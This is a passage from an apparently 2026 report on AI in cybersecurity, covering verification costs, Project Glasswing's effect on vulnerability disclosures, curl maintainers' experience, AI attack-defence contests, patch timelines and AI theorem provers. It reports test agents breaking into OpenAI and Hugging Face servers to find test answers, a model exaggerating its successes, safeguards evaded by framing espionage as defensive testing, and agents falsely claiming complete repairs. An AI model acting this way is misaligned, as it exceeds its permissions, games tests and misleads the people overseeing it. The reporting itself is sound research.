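However easy proofs become to produce, somebody has to decide what the software should do. A Strange Attractor cites a 2024 paper that found ten errors in the specifications of real libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Old software is particularly hard to specify. Banks and governments still run many programs in COBOL, a language that each vendor extended in its own way, and the original programmers have often left. Researchers in the 1990s tried to define the language's meaning precisely, but said their work applied to only "40% of COBOL". AI can help reconstruct what such a program does, but it can't determine from the code alone which behaviour the owners want and which is a mistake they tolerate.

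Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is much easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand, so he counts the change as progress. He suggests that AI could translate between formal specifications and ordinary language, though he accepts that some details may be lost. Theorem Labs proposes that people write one generator for each type of task and use it to produce the specification for each program. That could save a lot of work when many programs have similar requirements, such as behaving exactly like an older version, but an error in the generator could affect all of them.

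Cheaper proofs also don't settle who should pay to verify shared software. If 10,000 companies use a free library and a proof would save each of them $1,000, the proof is worth $10 million to them together. At a price of $2 million, each could contribute $200 and come out ahead. But no company would pay the whole price, and each would prefer the others to pay. The library's maintainers, who may be volunteers, would have to do the work and would get little of the benefit. AI would have to bring the price below $1,000 before any one company had reason to pay for the proof alone.

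A Strange Attractor therefore addresses much of its advice to charitable funders. It suggests that they either fund ambitious research to make AI much better at verification, or help verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the results. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* also proposes funding an international fellowship, which would train computer scientists to use AI and formal methods on critical infrastructure and then take those skills back to their own countries.

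## Who gained when defenders and attackers had capable AI

Proofs still cover very little of the software in use, so most defenders depend on finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. Some got a head start on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and Anthropic said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations. IBM said in May that it had joined, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

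For a few months, some large software makers had a much better search tool than others. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a working paper from Queen Mary University of London, Mosk (2026) uses this difference to estimate how much the model helped defenders and whether attackers lost anything.

### Disclosures by firms with early access

Public databases record each disclosed vulnerability with a number, a date, the firm whose product it affects and often the person who found it. Mosk compared the monthly disclosures for 13 firms (the launch partners and IBM) with those for 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could have joined.

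The method compares how much each group changed. Suppose firms with the model went from 30 disclosures a month to 75, while firms without it went from 10 to 12. The first group grew by a factor of 2.5 and the second by 1.2. If the first group would otherwise have grown like the second, the model multiplied its disclosures by 2.5/1.2, or about 2.1. Mosk's version for many firms and months is

log(1 + *N*) = firm's usual level + month's effect on all firms + *β* × access,

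where *N* is a firm's disclosures in a month and access is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before. He estimated *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures more than doubled, which for a firm with the average 29 a month means about 36 more.

Disclosures of serious flaws also increased, with those of high-impact vulnerabilities (the ones that allow the most damage) rising about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a test can confirm. The median time between reserving a number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports.

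The estimate would be wrong if the two groups had already been diverging, or if China had started to withhold disclosures. Mosk found no clear divergence in the months before early access, and Chinese firms published more of their own vulnerabilities after the launch (62 a month, up from 46). Adding Russian firms did not change the estimate, but the nine in his sample had only ten disclosed vulnerabilities between them, too few to have much effect.

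A harder problem is that Anthropic did not choose the firms at random. It chose large American companies whose software many others depend on, and such companies may have been about to search harder anyway. Mosk tried several other comparisons. The percentages here follow from his coefficients:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | +119% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the 13 firms their own earlier trend | +99% |
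| Chinese firms, allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch one year earlier | −3% |

The third row matters because Claude Opus 4.6 was on general sale, but not to Chinese firms. Part of the doubling may therefore come from a model that any American competitor could also buy. The fourth row removes the difference between countries, but it ends before the June expansion, so it misses the months when disclosures rose most. Its estimate is also much less certain statistically.

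The figure in the fourth row may also be too low because at least one of Mosk's 26 comparison firms, Cloudflare, had early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives Cloudflare as an example of a partner that had used the model to find many flaws. One misplaced firm would change little, but Anthropic did not name most of the organisations that had early access, so there may be others. The true effect of Mythos Preview on disclosures probably lies between the two extremes, and it is relative to firms that had weaker AI, not firms that had none.

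Cloudflare is also an example of how little disclosures can reveal about discoveries. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, by late May, but in Mosk's data it disclosed no vulnerabilities in April or May. Many of the bugs were presumably in systems that only Cloudflare runs, and such bugs seldom get a public identifier. Across all partners, Anthropic claimed more than 10,000 serious findings in about a month, while Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month. Much of the gap consisted of findings that were waiting to be fixed or published. Neither figure measures how many flaws remain, so a firm that discloses twice as many flaws may have removed most of them from its systems or only a small share.

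### Who found the additional flaws

The average firm with access to Mythos Preview published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch, and 32 afterwards. This rise is the most direct sign that the model helped. But reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, also rose, from 18 a month to 54. Outsiders account for about two fifths of the total rise, staff for about a third, and finders not named in any source for the rest. Most of the additional outside reports came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Public AI models probably helped many of them, in which case Mosk's estimate includes some of the effect of AI in general.

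Experienced outsiders, by contrast, shifted towards other firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had reported at least one vulnerability in 2024 and did not work for the 13 firms. Those who had searched only those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They did not become less active. If they moved because the vendors were now finding the easier flaws first, other firms got some of the benefit without having the model. However, their reports on the 13 firms' code may have started to decline in 2025, so Glasswing may not have caused all of the decline.

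### Whether attackers lost anything

Attackers use only a small fraction of published vulnerabilities. By late October 2026, they had exploited 2.4% of the vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 in the Glasswing firms' products, and about 1.5% of those in other products. So a large rise in disclosures won't necessarily increase or reduce attacks much.

Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers were already using it on the day it became public. The probability that a disclosed flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms.

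The 60 to 70% fall was in the share of disclosed flaws that were zero-days, not in the number of zero-day attacks. Suppose a group of firms discloses 400 flaws a month, of which 4, or 1%, are zero-days. If the firms then find and disclose 600 more that no attacker knew about, the share drops to 0.4%, a fall of 60%, although attackers are using as many zero-days as before. Mosk says this is what happened. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change detectably, and he calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

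The count is too imprecise to show that nothing changed. His standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly three quarters in zero-days to a rise of about four fifths. The comparison also ends with flaws published in May, so it covers only the first two months after the launch. Data on the Chinese firms add little, because the first evidence that attackers have used a flaw in a Chinese product typically appears about six months after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for the Glasswing firms.

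The number of flaws exploited did not clearly rise, which is still mildly good news for defenders. One would have expected more attacks, because attackers can learn where to look from each disclosure and the new flaws seemed as dangerous as the old. EPSS, a public forecasting system, gave them about the same chance of exploitation as earlier flaws, and the number with published exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws available, so a longer list does not make them attack more.

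Defenders have gained in the stronger sense only if they are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. The number of zero-days should then fall, not just the share. It may be too early to see a fall, because the 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably prepared most of those they used in mid-2026 before the launch. Or the two sides may still be finding mostly different flaws, as the model of a limited stock predicts for software that neither has searched thoroughly.

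Mosk's study has two other limits. It records when a vendor publishes a fix, but not when anyone installs it. It also covers a period when defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had only weaker tools, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides have it.

### What maintainers found in the reports

Most of the large numbers about AI and vulnerabilities come from companies that sell the AI. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but confirmed the model's high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%).

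Some of the flaws AI found were clearly important. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that a browser uses to recognise a bank's website. Mosk cites an earlier case from 2024, when Google used test programs written by AI to find a memory error in OpenSSL, the best-known encryption library. Together with Mozilla's 271 repairs in Firefox, these cases are strong evidence that AI finds more than unimportant errors in neglected code.

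The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data, had a different experience. It has about 176,000 lines of code and runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that a scan with Mythos Preview had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability, and rated its severity low. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, although he thought that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than older, non-AI tools.

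The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Several other AI tools had already examined curl, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg's team also hadn't run the scan themselves and didn't know how thorough it had been.

Later events also showed that curl had many flaws left. AISLE, which sells AI for finding vulnerabilities, says that Stenberg's announcement set off a wave of research and that the next release had a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of which it claims to have found. A security engineer at Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. By mid-June the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). In October the project brought a release forward because of what Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl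 vulnerabilities*, called "a rather significant flaw", and it planned to fix 21 less serious ones at the same time.

By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, so the single finding from the May scan is very weak evidence of how many flaws remained.

That month Anthropic sent curl the results of another service, which regularly scans open-source projects. It claimed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

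| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

The service's success rate was 91% if success means identifying a real problem (41 of the 45 reports), or 11% if it means identifying a vulnerability (five reports). The second figure would have been higher a year earlier, because the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Vendors' success rates are hard to interpret without knowing who judged the reports and by what standard.

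Reports from other people have become more accurate too. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and that nearly all the reporters now used AI. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. Invented reports, which had been a serious problem for the project, no longer were.

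Each of these reporters told the maintainers what they had found, but an attacker could have run the same public models on the same public code and kept the flaws secret. The curl records show that AI makes flaws easier for anyone to find, but they don't show how often an attacker found one first. Stenberg thinks many of the flaws depend on sequences of options that no real application would use, so attackers may have little interest in them.

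### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the flaws themselves and giving both sides the same AI. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested only the defenders. In its final, in August 2025, the competing teams' automated systems found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted and patched 61%, or about four-fifths of those they found. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that programmers leave by accident. Nobody was attacking the programs, so the contest did not test whether attackers could have worked faster than the defenders.

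*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents, one to defend its own machine and one to break into the opponent's. The defending agents had full control of their machines, while the attacking agents had only the target's address.

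With two teams in each match, there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Attackers got in 13 times, or 28.3%. The success of the defenders depends on the definition:

| What counts as a successful defence | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patching at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patching one and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no intrusion at any time | 7 | 15.2% |

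Defenders did significantly better than attackers by the first definition, but there was no statistically significant difference by the other two. The second definition is closest to ordinary work, because a company normally has to keep its website running while protecting it. More than half of the defenders who patched something failed to keep every service available throughout, which supports the argument that errors harm defenders more than attackers.

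Balassone and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the agents' software, present the study as evidence against an attackers' advantage, but the evidence is weak. With 46 attempts on each side, the results under the strictest definition are compatible with attackers being ahead by as much as 30 percentage points.

That definition is also odd because it counts a defence as a failure if nobody broke in but the agent had patched nothing. Attackers entered only 13 of the 46 machines, so if success means keeping attackers out, defenders succeeded 72% of the time. But many of them succeeded because the attacker ran out of time or ability. The most common outcome was a draw in which neither side captured anything. Current models are also far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, and might do better in either role.

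### Tests on flaws that no model had seen

In many tests, a model may already have read about a public vulnerability and its fix. A newer study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by testing seven AI systems in five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix. Each system had up to three hours to write an exploit or a fix, and received a score between 0 and 1. On average, fixes scored higher than exploits in two of the environments and lower in three. In two of those three, every system scored 0 for fixes.

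The results also varied between models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, averaged 0.59 for attack, compared with 0.60 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If open-weight models can attack this well, restricting access to frontier models gives defenders less extra time. But the sample is small, and the software around each model affects its score, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Heldt and colleagues also gave three systems the same 209 publicly known memory errors:

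| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

The models in the first two rows used the same surrounding software. The newer GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs than GPT-5.3-Codex. We would expect this result if progress helped attackers first, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

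An attack in this test also only had to trigger the error observably, which is much easier than writing an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal. In a separate academic test that Mosk cites, GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of 898 real vulnerabilities, about 13%, and Mythos Preview for 157. The near-perfect attack score in the table therefore exaggerates what GPT-5.5 could do to a real system.

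In the most lopsided result, from repeated contests in which a defending agent patched the code and an attacking agent then responded, attackers won 115 of 117 rounds. They could read the patch and often had an earlier exploit to start from, like someone attacking open-source software just after a fix appears. But attackers also won a round if the patch broke the program, and Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to see what had happened to the patch. So we don't know how many of the 115 wins came from successful attacks rather than bad repairs.

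In 92 of the 524 cases (18%) where a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked, though some of these repairs were unfinished. CSET called this danger "patching the exploit". The agents often failed to notice it, and in the unpublished environments, nine of the twelve repairs they claimed were complete earned less than full marks. Maintainers see people exploiting the same weakness in practice. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to search them for related mistakes and omissions.

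### Simulated and real intrusions

Finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of breaking into an organisation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. According to Mosk's summary, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier.

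Nobody defended the simulated network by checking alerts, locking accounts or disconnecting machines. This favours the attacker more as attacks get longer. If each step carried an independent 5% chance of detection, an intruder would finish all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. The tests are good evidence that models can now carry out a long attack, but they don't measure how often one would succeed against an organisation that monitors its network. Many small organisations, however, have nobody doing that monitoring.

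Real attacks face whatever defences their victims have. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers got into a few of the targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its successes, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

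People still chose the targets and made the main decisions, but AI had evidently moved beyond helping with single stages of an attack. The account comes from the company whose model the attackers used. A similar campaign using another company's model, or a model running on the attackers' own computers, might never become public.

Heldt and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, AI agents broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards, and they were looking for the answers to the test. They coordinated through unauthorised channels and used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past network restrictions. This is better evidence of offensive ability than a simulation, because both companies had real systems to protect. But it was a single incident, and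 the agents had an AI developer's computing power, which few criminals could match.

No comparable figures show how often AI contributes to attacks in general. Mosk's catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities are among the best records of what attackers do, but they list when somebody first reported an attack and don't identify the tools used. If attackers began using AI to exploit the same number of flaws more cheaply, or to hit more victims with each flaw, the counts would stay the same. The catalogues also leave out attacks that rely on deception or stolen passwords instead of a flaw.

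Mosk's comparison could become more informative as other models catch up with Mythos Preview. If defenders have been finding flaws that attackers would have used, the number of zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products should fall over the next year or two, relative to firms that started searching later. If defenders used their early lead only to find flaws that attackers were ignoring, that number should stay about the same, or rise once attackers can search equally well.

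## Whether repairs reach users in time

A defender who finds a flaw first gains nothing until users install the repair. Mosk's data stop on the day a vendor publishes a fix, so they leave out installation, which is often the slowest step. Defenders have to get repairs installed before attackers have equally good search tools and, once a flaw is public, before attackers start using it.

### How soon attackers get the same tools

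The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time an open model takes to match the best closed one is therefore a rough measure of the defenders' head start. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

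The 4-month figure comes from 70 exercises in separate skills, such as finding flaws. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from AISI's 32-step simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was about 5 months behind on the exercises. On the network, it did worse than a Claude model released 7 months earlier. That Claude model was not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on the network was more than 7 months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

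If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this extrapolation because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The first evidence since then is mixed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open model announced in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed the simulated network once in ten attempts, three months after the launch of Mythos Preview, which had managed three in ten. But on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, while the leading closed models did so for 20 on average. Open models seem to be much closer to closed ones on long attacks against weak networks than on difficult exploits.

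Some attackers won't have to wait for an open model. The group that used Claude, a closed model, for espionage in 2025 got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation. In May 2026, its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gave a mean of 830 days for flaws from 2018 and 2.4 days for flaws from 2026. Other readings that year were between one and two days.

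Much of this fall arises because the Clock groups flaws by the year in their public identifier. By May 2026, attackers had had eight years to start using a flaw from 2018 but little more than four months to start using one from 2026, so the 2026 group could not yet include long delays. If attackers started using 100 of each year's flaws on the day of publication and another 100 exactly four years later, the mean delay measured in May 2026 would be two years for 2018 and zero for 2026, even though attackers' behaviour had not changed. The 2026 group also contained only 44 flaws.

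The early figures have the opposite problem. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, started its catalogue of exploited flaws only in November 2021, so the recorded date of a 2018 attack may be several years too late. The Clock tries to correct for this by using the publication dates of exploits. Jericho, who works on a rival database, also criticises the disclosure dates in *Zero Day Clock* (2026). The rival database lists 89 zero-days for 2024, compared with the Clock's 320.

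The Zero Day Clock includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, about 1.5% of the total, so its data can't show that all flaws get exploited. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* nevertheless takes the data to mean that no current flaw remains unexploited for more than six weeks.

It is fairer to group flaws by the date when evidence of exploitation first appeared, because each period then includes old flaws as well as new ones. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from a company that sells data on exploited flaws, allows this comparison:

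| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, so attackers got faster, but by much less than the Clock implies. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calls early exploitation steady because attackers used roughly 200 flaws within a month of their publication, about as many as in earlier periods.

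That total combines the first two rows of the table, which moved in opposite directions. In six months, attackers started using almost as many flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication as they had in the whole of 2025. We would expect such a rise if AI were helping attackers turn published information into exploits. However, the rise covers only one half-year, and better detection may explain some of it. VulnCheck began adding attacks on its own decoy machines to the data in October 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*).

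### How long each step of a repair takes

Before a repair protects anyone, people have to confirm the report, write a patch, test it, release it and install it. There are usable figures for some of these steps:

| Step | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Confirming a report | No average, but outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 in "the last few months" |
| Writing a patch | Two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects |
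| Testing it | No separate figure |
| Releasing it | No separate figure, but FreeBSD took seven days from private report to public patch |
| Installing it | Median of 43 days |

The first step, checking the reports, already has a long queue. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 reports high or critical, and checkers had reviewed 1,752 of them, leaving 4,450. At the same pace, checking the rest would take two and a half times as long as the work up to then, or about eight months if "the last few months" means three. The 16,817 possible flaws with lower ratings would take more than two years after that. These estimates assume the model finds nothing new and nobody hires more checkers.

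Anthropic estimates that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing the details. Anthropic says releasing them would put users at risk. It adds that many reports were recent and that it may have missed some patches, though it accepts that maintainers are overloaded. These points partly explain why so few patches were counted, but outsiders can't tell how much.

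The average of two weeks to write a patch is probably too low, because it can only include flaws that already have a patch. Suppose maintainers receive ten reports and patch three flaws in one week and the other seven in 13 weeks. After a month, the average would be one week, but the final average would be more than nine. If two weeks were typical, we would also expect more than 75 of the 530 reported flaws to have patches, unless most of the reports were very recent.

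The backlog had not visibly cleared by the middle of the year. Garrity reports that Anthropic's public ledger had received no new entries since its launch in May, and that more than 150 findings had passed the deadline for disclosure. Anthropic may have neglected to update the ledger, but the ledger is the main public record of progress.

Companies repairing their own code are doing better. Mosk found that vendors' repair times did not lengthen as their disclosures rose, and Anthropic says customers of its new scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Companies in this position don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to look at the problem. For shared open-source code, the number of maintainers may now matter more than the ability to find flaws. Some projects, including curl, have stopped paying rewards for reports because they receive so many, according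 to CIS's *Security Stagflation*.

Organisations were taking longer to install patches even before the current wave of AI-discovered flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). That median presumably leaves out unfinished repairs. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before.

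In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and let them postpone less urgent ones. The shortest deadline is three days, for flaws that meet conditions such as known exploitation and exposure to the internet. The median organisation in Verizon's data takes 14 times as long. The order could still help, because an agency that postpones most repairs has more staff for the few urgent ones.

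The head start looks long enough to fix a single flaw. Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, about two months in total, while open models take 4 to 7 months to catch up. The problem is that flaws have to wait in queues. If checking the remaining serious reports takes eight months from late May, it will last until January 2027. Open models would have caught up with Mythos Preview before then if the usual lag applies.

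The gap between attack and repair times is much smaller once a flaw is public. Attackers began using 39% of the flaws first exploited in early 2026 within 31 days of publication. At 31 days, the median repair would still need another 12 days. Defenders have more than a month to repair most exploited flaws, so installing repairs faster would prevent many attacks, though not all.

### What attackers learn from a patch

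A patch changes the code at or near the flaw, so someone who compares the old and new versions has to study only the few places that changed instead of the whole program. The change also suggests what was wrong. For example, if the new version rejects requests above a certain length, the old one probably mishandled long requests.

AI shortens the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit, as Calif's work on FreeBSD showed, but it hardly changes the work of installing the patch on every machine.

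Researchers usually publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after its patch is released, to give users time to update. The median installation time is 43 days, so many users will still be exposed when the details appear. The delay also gives little protection against an attacker who has already studied the patch.

A developer can release a patch without announcing that it repairs a vulnerability. Of the 75 patches in Anthropic's figures, 10 had no public advisory. Leaving out the announcement may keep casual attackers from learning of the flaw, but administrators won't know that the update is urgent. Attackers who routinely compare software versions will notice the flaw anyway, so secrecy may do defenders more harm than good.

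So far, publishing flaws that AI found has not led to an unusual number of attacks. Garrity combined two lists of such flaws, 1,061 in total, and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws. Attackers had exploited only one of the 126 Glasswing findings with a public identifier. Both numbers could rise, because 30% of the flaws that attackers started exploiting in early 2026 had been public for more than a year.

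### How good AI-written patches are

AI could shorten the queue by writing patches as well as finding flaws. Anthropic's customers made their 2,100 repairs with Claude Opus 4.7, at about 100 a day, but Anthropic doesn't say how many worked. In the tests by Heldt and colleagues, another exploit still worked in 18% of cases where an AI defender had blocked the original. At that rate, customers would believe they had fixed about 380 flaws that were still exploitable. The real number may be much lower, because these customers know their own code and can review each change.

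AI can also help to check patches, at least for memory errors. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* is a field report by Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in more than 30 open-source projects. The firm asked a version of GPT-5.5 to look for dangerous errors in the compression library zlib. The model judged that another reading of the code wouldn't be worthwhile because people had already read it so thoroughly, and built a set of fuzzing tests instead. Trail of Bits says this took a day and would have taken a skilled researcher weeks.

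The model also set aside one real crash because a program using zlib was extremely unlikely to cause it. Good judgement of this kind could save maintainers a lot of time, because they would have fewer reports to confirm. But Trail of Bits had given the model strict rules about what counted as a reportable flaw, and warns that an agent without them will confidently produce large numbers of worthless reports.

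The field report contains no results about patches. Maintainers could rerun the same tests on repaired code to see whether it still crashes, but a patch can stop a compression library from crashing and make it return the wrong data. Maintainers therefore also need tests of what the program is supposed to do, and many old programs have few. So good bug-finding results are weak evidence that maintainers could safely let AI install its own patches.

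### Machines that seldom or never get patches

Some owners can't install a good patch as soon as it is available. A factory or water plant may be able to update its control equipment only when it stops for maintenance. If that happens once a year, the owner will wait an average of six months, and up to twelve, to install a patch released at a random time. That delay could be at least as long as the lag between closed and open models. Devices and programs that nobody maintains may never get a patch, but anybody can use AI to look for flaws in them.

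Of the 495 flaws that attackers first exploited in early 2026, 55 had been public for more than four years. Some victims may have been slow to install an available patch, so we can't tell from this figure how many machines were impossible to repair. Garrity lists cameras and industrial systems among the targets of 2025, but the most frequent targets were network edge devices, such as firewalls, which stand between an organisation's network and the internet.

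Automatic updates could cut the 43-day delay to a few days for ordinary laptops and browsers, which can be restarted with little disruption. They are less suitable for a pump controller, where a faulty update could stop the pump, and they can't help if nobody writes a patch.

Isolation protects a machine by preventing attackers from reaching it. A plant can keep its controllers off the internet, so that an intruder has to get through other systems first. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login. But a firewall with an unpatched flaw can't reliably isolate anything. CISA issued a separate order in 2026 about edge devices that manufacturers no longer support. Owners will often have to replace these devices.

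Defenders who can't repair a flaw may still be able to stop an attack on it if they detect the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current AI models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to notice. That was in March 2026, so it may not apply to newer models.

Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that AI does not yet get attackers into organisations with sound basic security, because the campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. This is a good reason to fix those weaknesses first, but the general claim is too strong. They also describe how OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw on their way into Hugging Face in July. Installing every available patch would not have protected an organisation against that flaw.

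## How much verification work current AI can do

Proving software correct before release would spare users the race to install a patch, and current AI can already do part of that work. The easiest part is proving a theorem that people have already stated. Writing a program and its proof from a given specification is harder. Writing the specification is harder still, because no checker can test whether it expresses what people want.

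### How an AI prover works

An AI prover proposes part or all of a proof, a proof checker accepts or rejects it, and the prover uses the error message to revise a rejected attempt. In the buffer example, the checker might report that the proof still has to show *i* < *m*, given *i* < *n* and *n* ≤ *m*. Suppose the prover cites a lemma that derives *i* < *m* from *i* < *n* and *n* < *m*. The checker rejects this step because *n* might equal *m*. The prover then cites a lemma that needs *n* ≤ *m* instead of *n* < *m*, and the checker accepts it.

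General-purpose models can often interpret a theorem correctly but make mistakes with the project's own lemmas and proof commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on an seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities, which has a three-step human proof. Both models recognised the setting, but they misused seL4's proof commands and cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of error messages didn't help.

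He and colleagues therefore trained two much smaller models on about 182,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs. Their system generates 128 possible next steps at a time with the trained model and runs each one in Isabelle, the proof checker that the seL4 team uses. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. It discards an unfinished proof if it duplicates another, or if a separate tool finds a case in which the remaining statement is false. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates and the tool ruled out 52% of the rest, which left about 2,250.

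The system then has to choose which unfinished proofs to continue. If the model gave the *L* steps of a proof the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, the proof's score is

(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*.

Dividing by *L* keeps the system from abandoning long proofs too early. If the model rates each of ten steps 80% likely, their combined probability is only 11%, so without the division they would rank below a single step rated 20%. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, an older automatic tool that uses no language model, tries to finish the most promising proofs.

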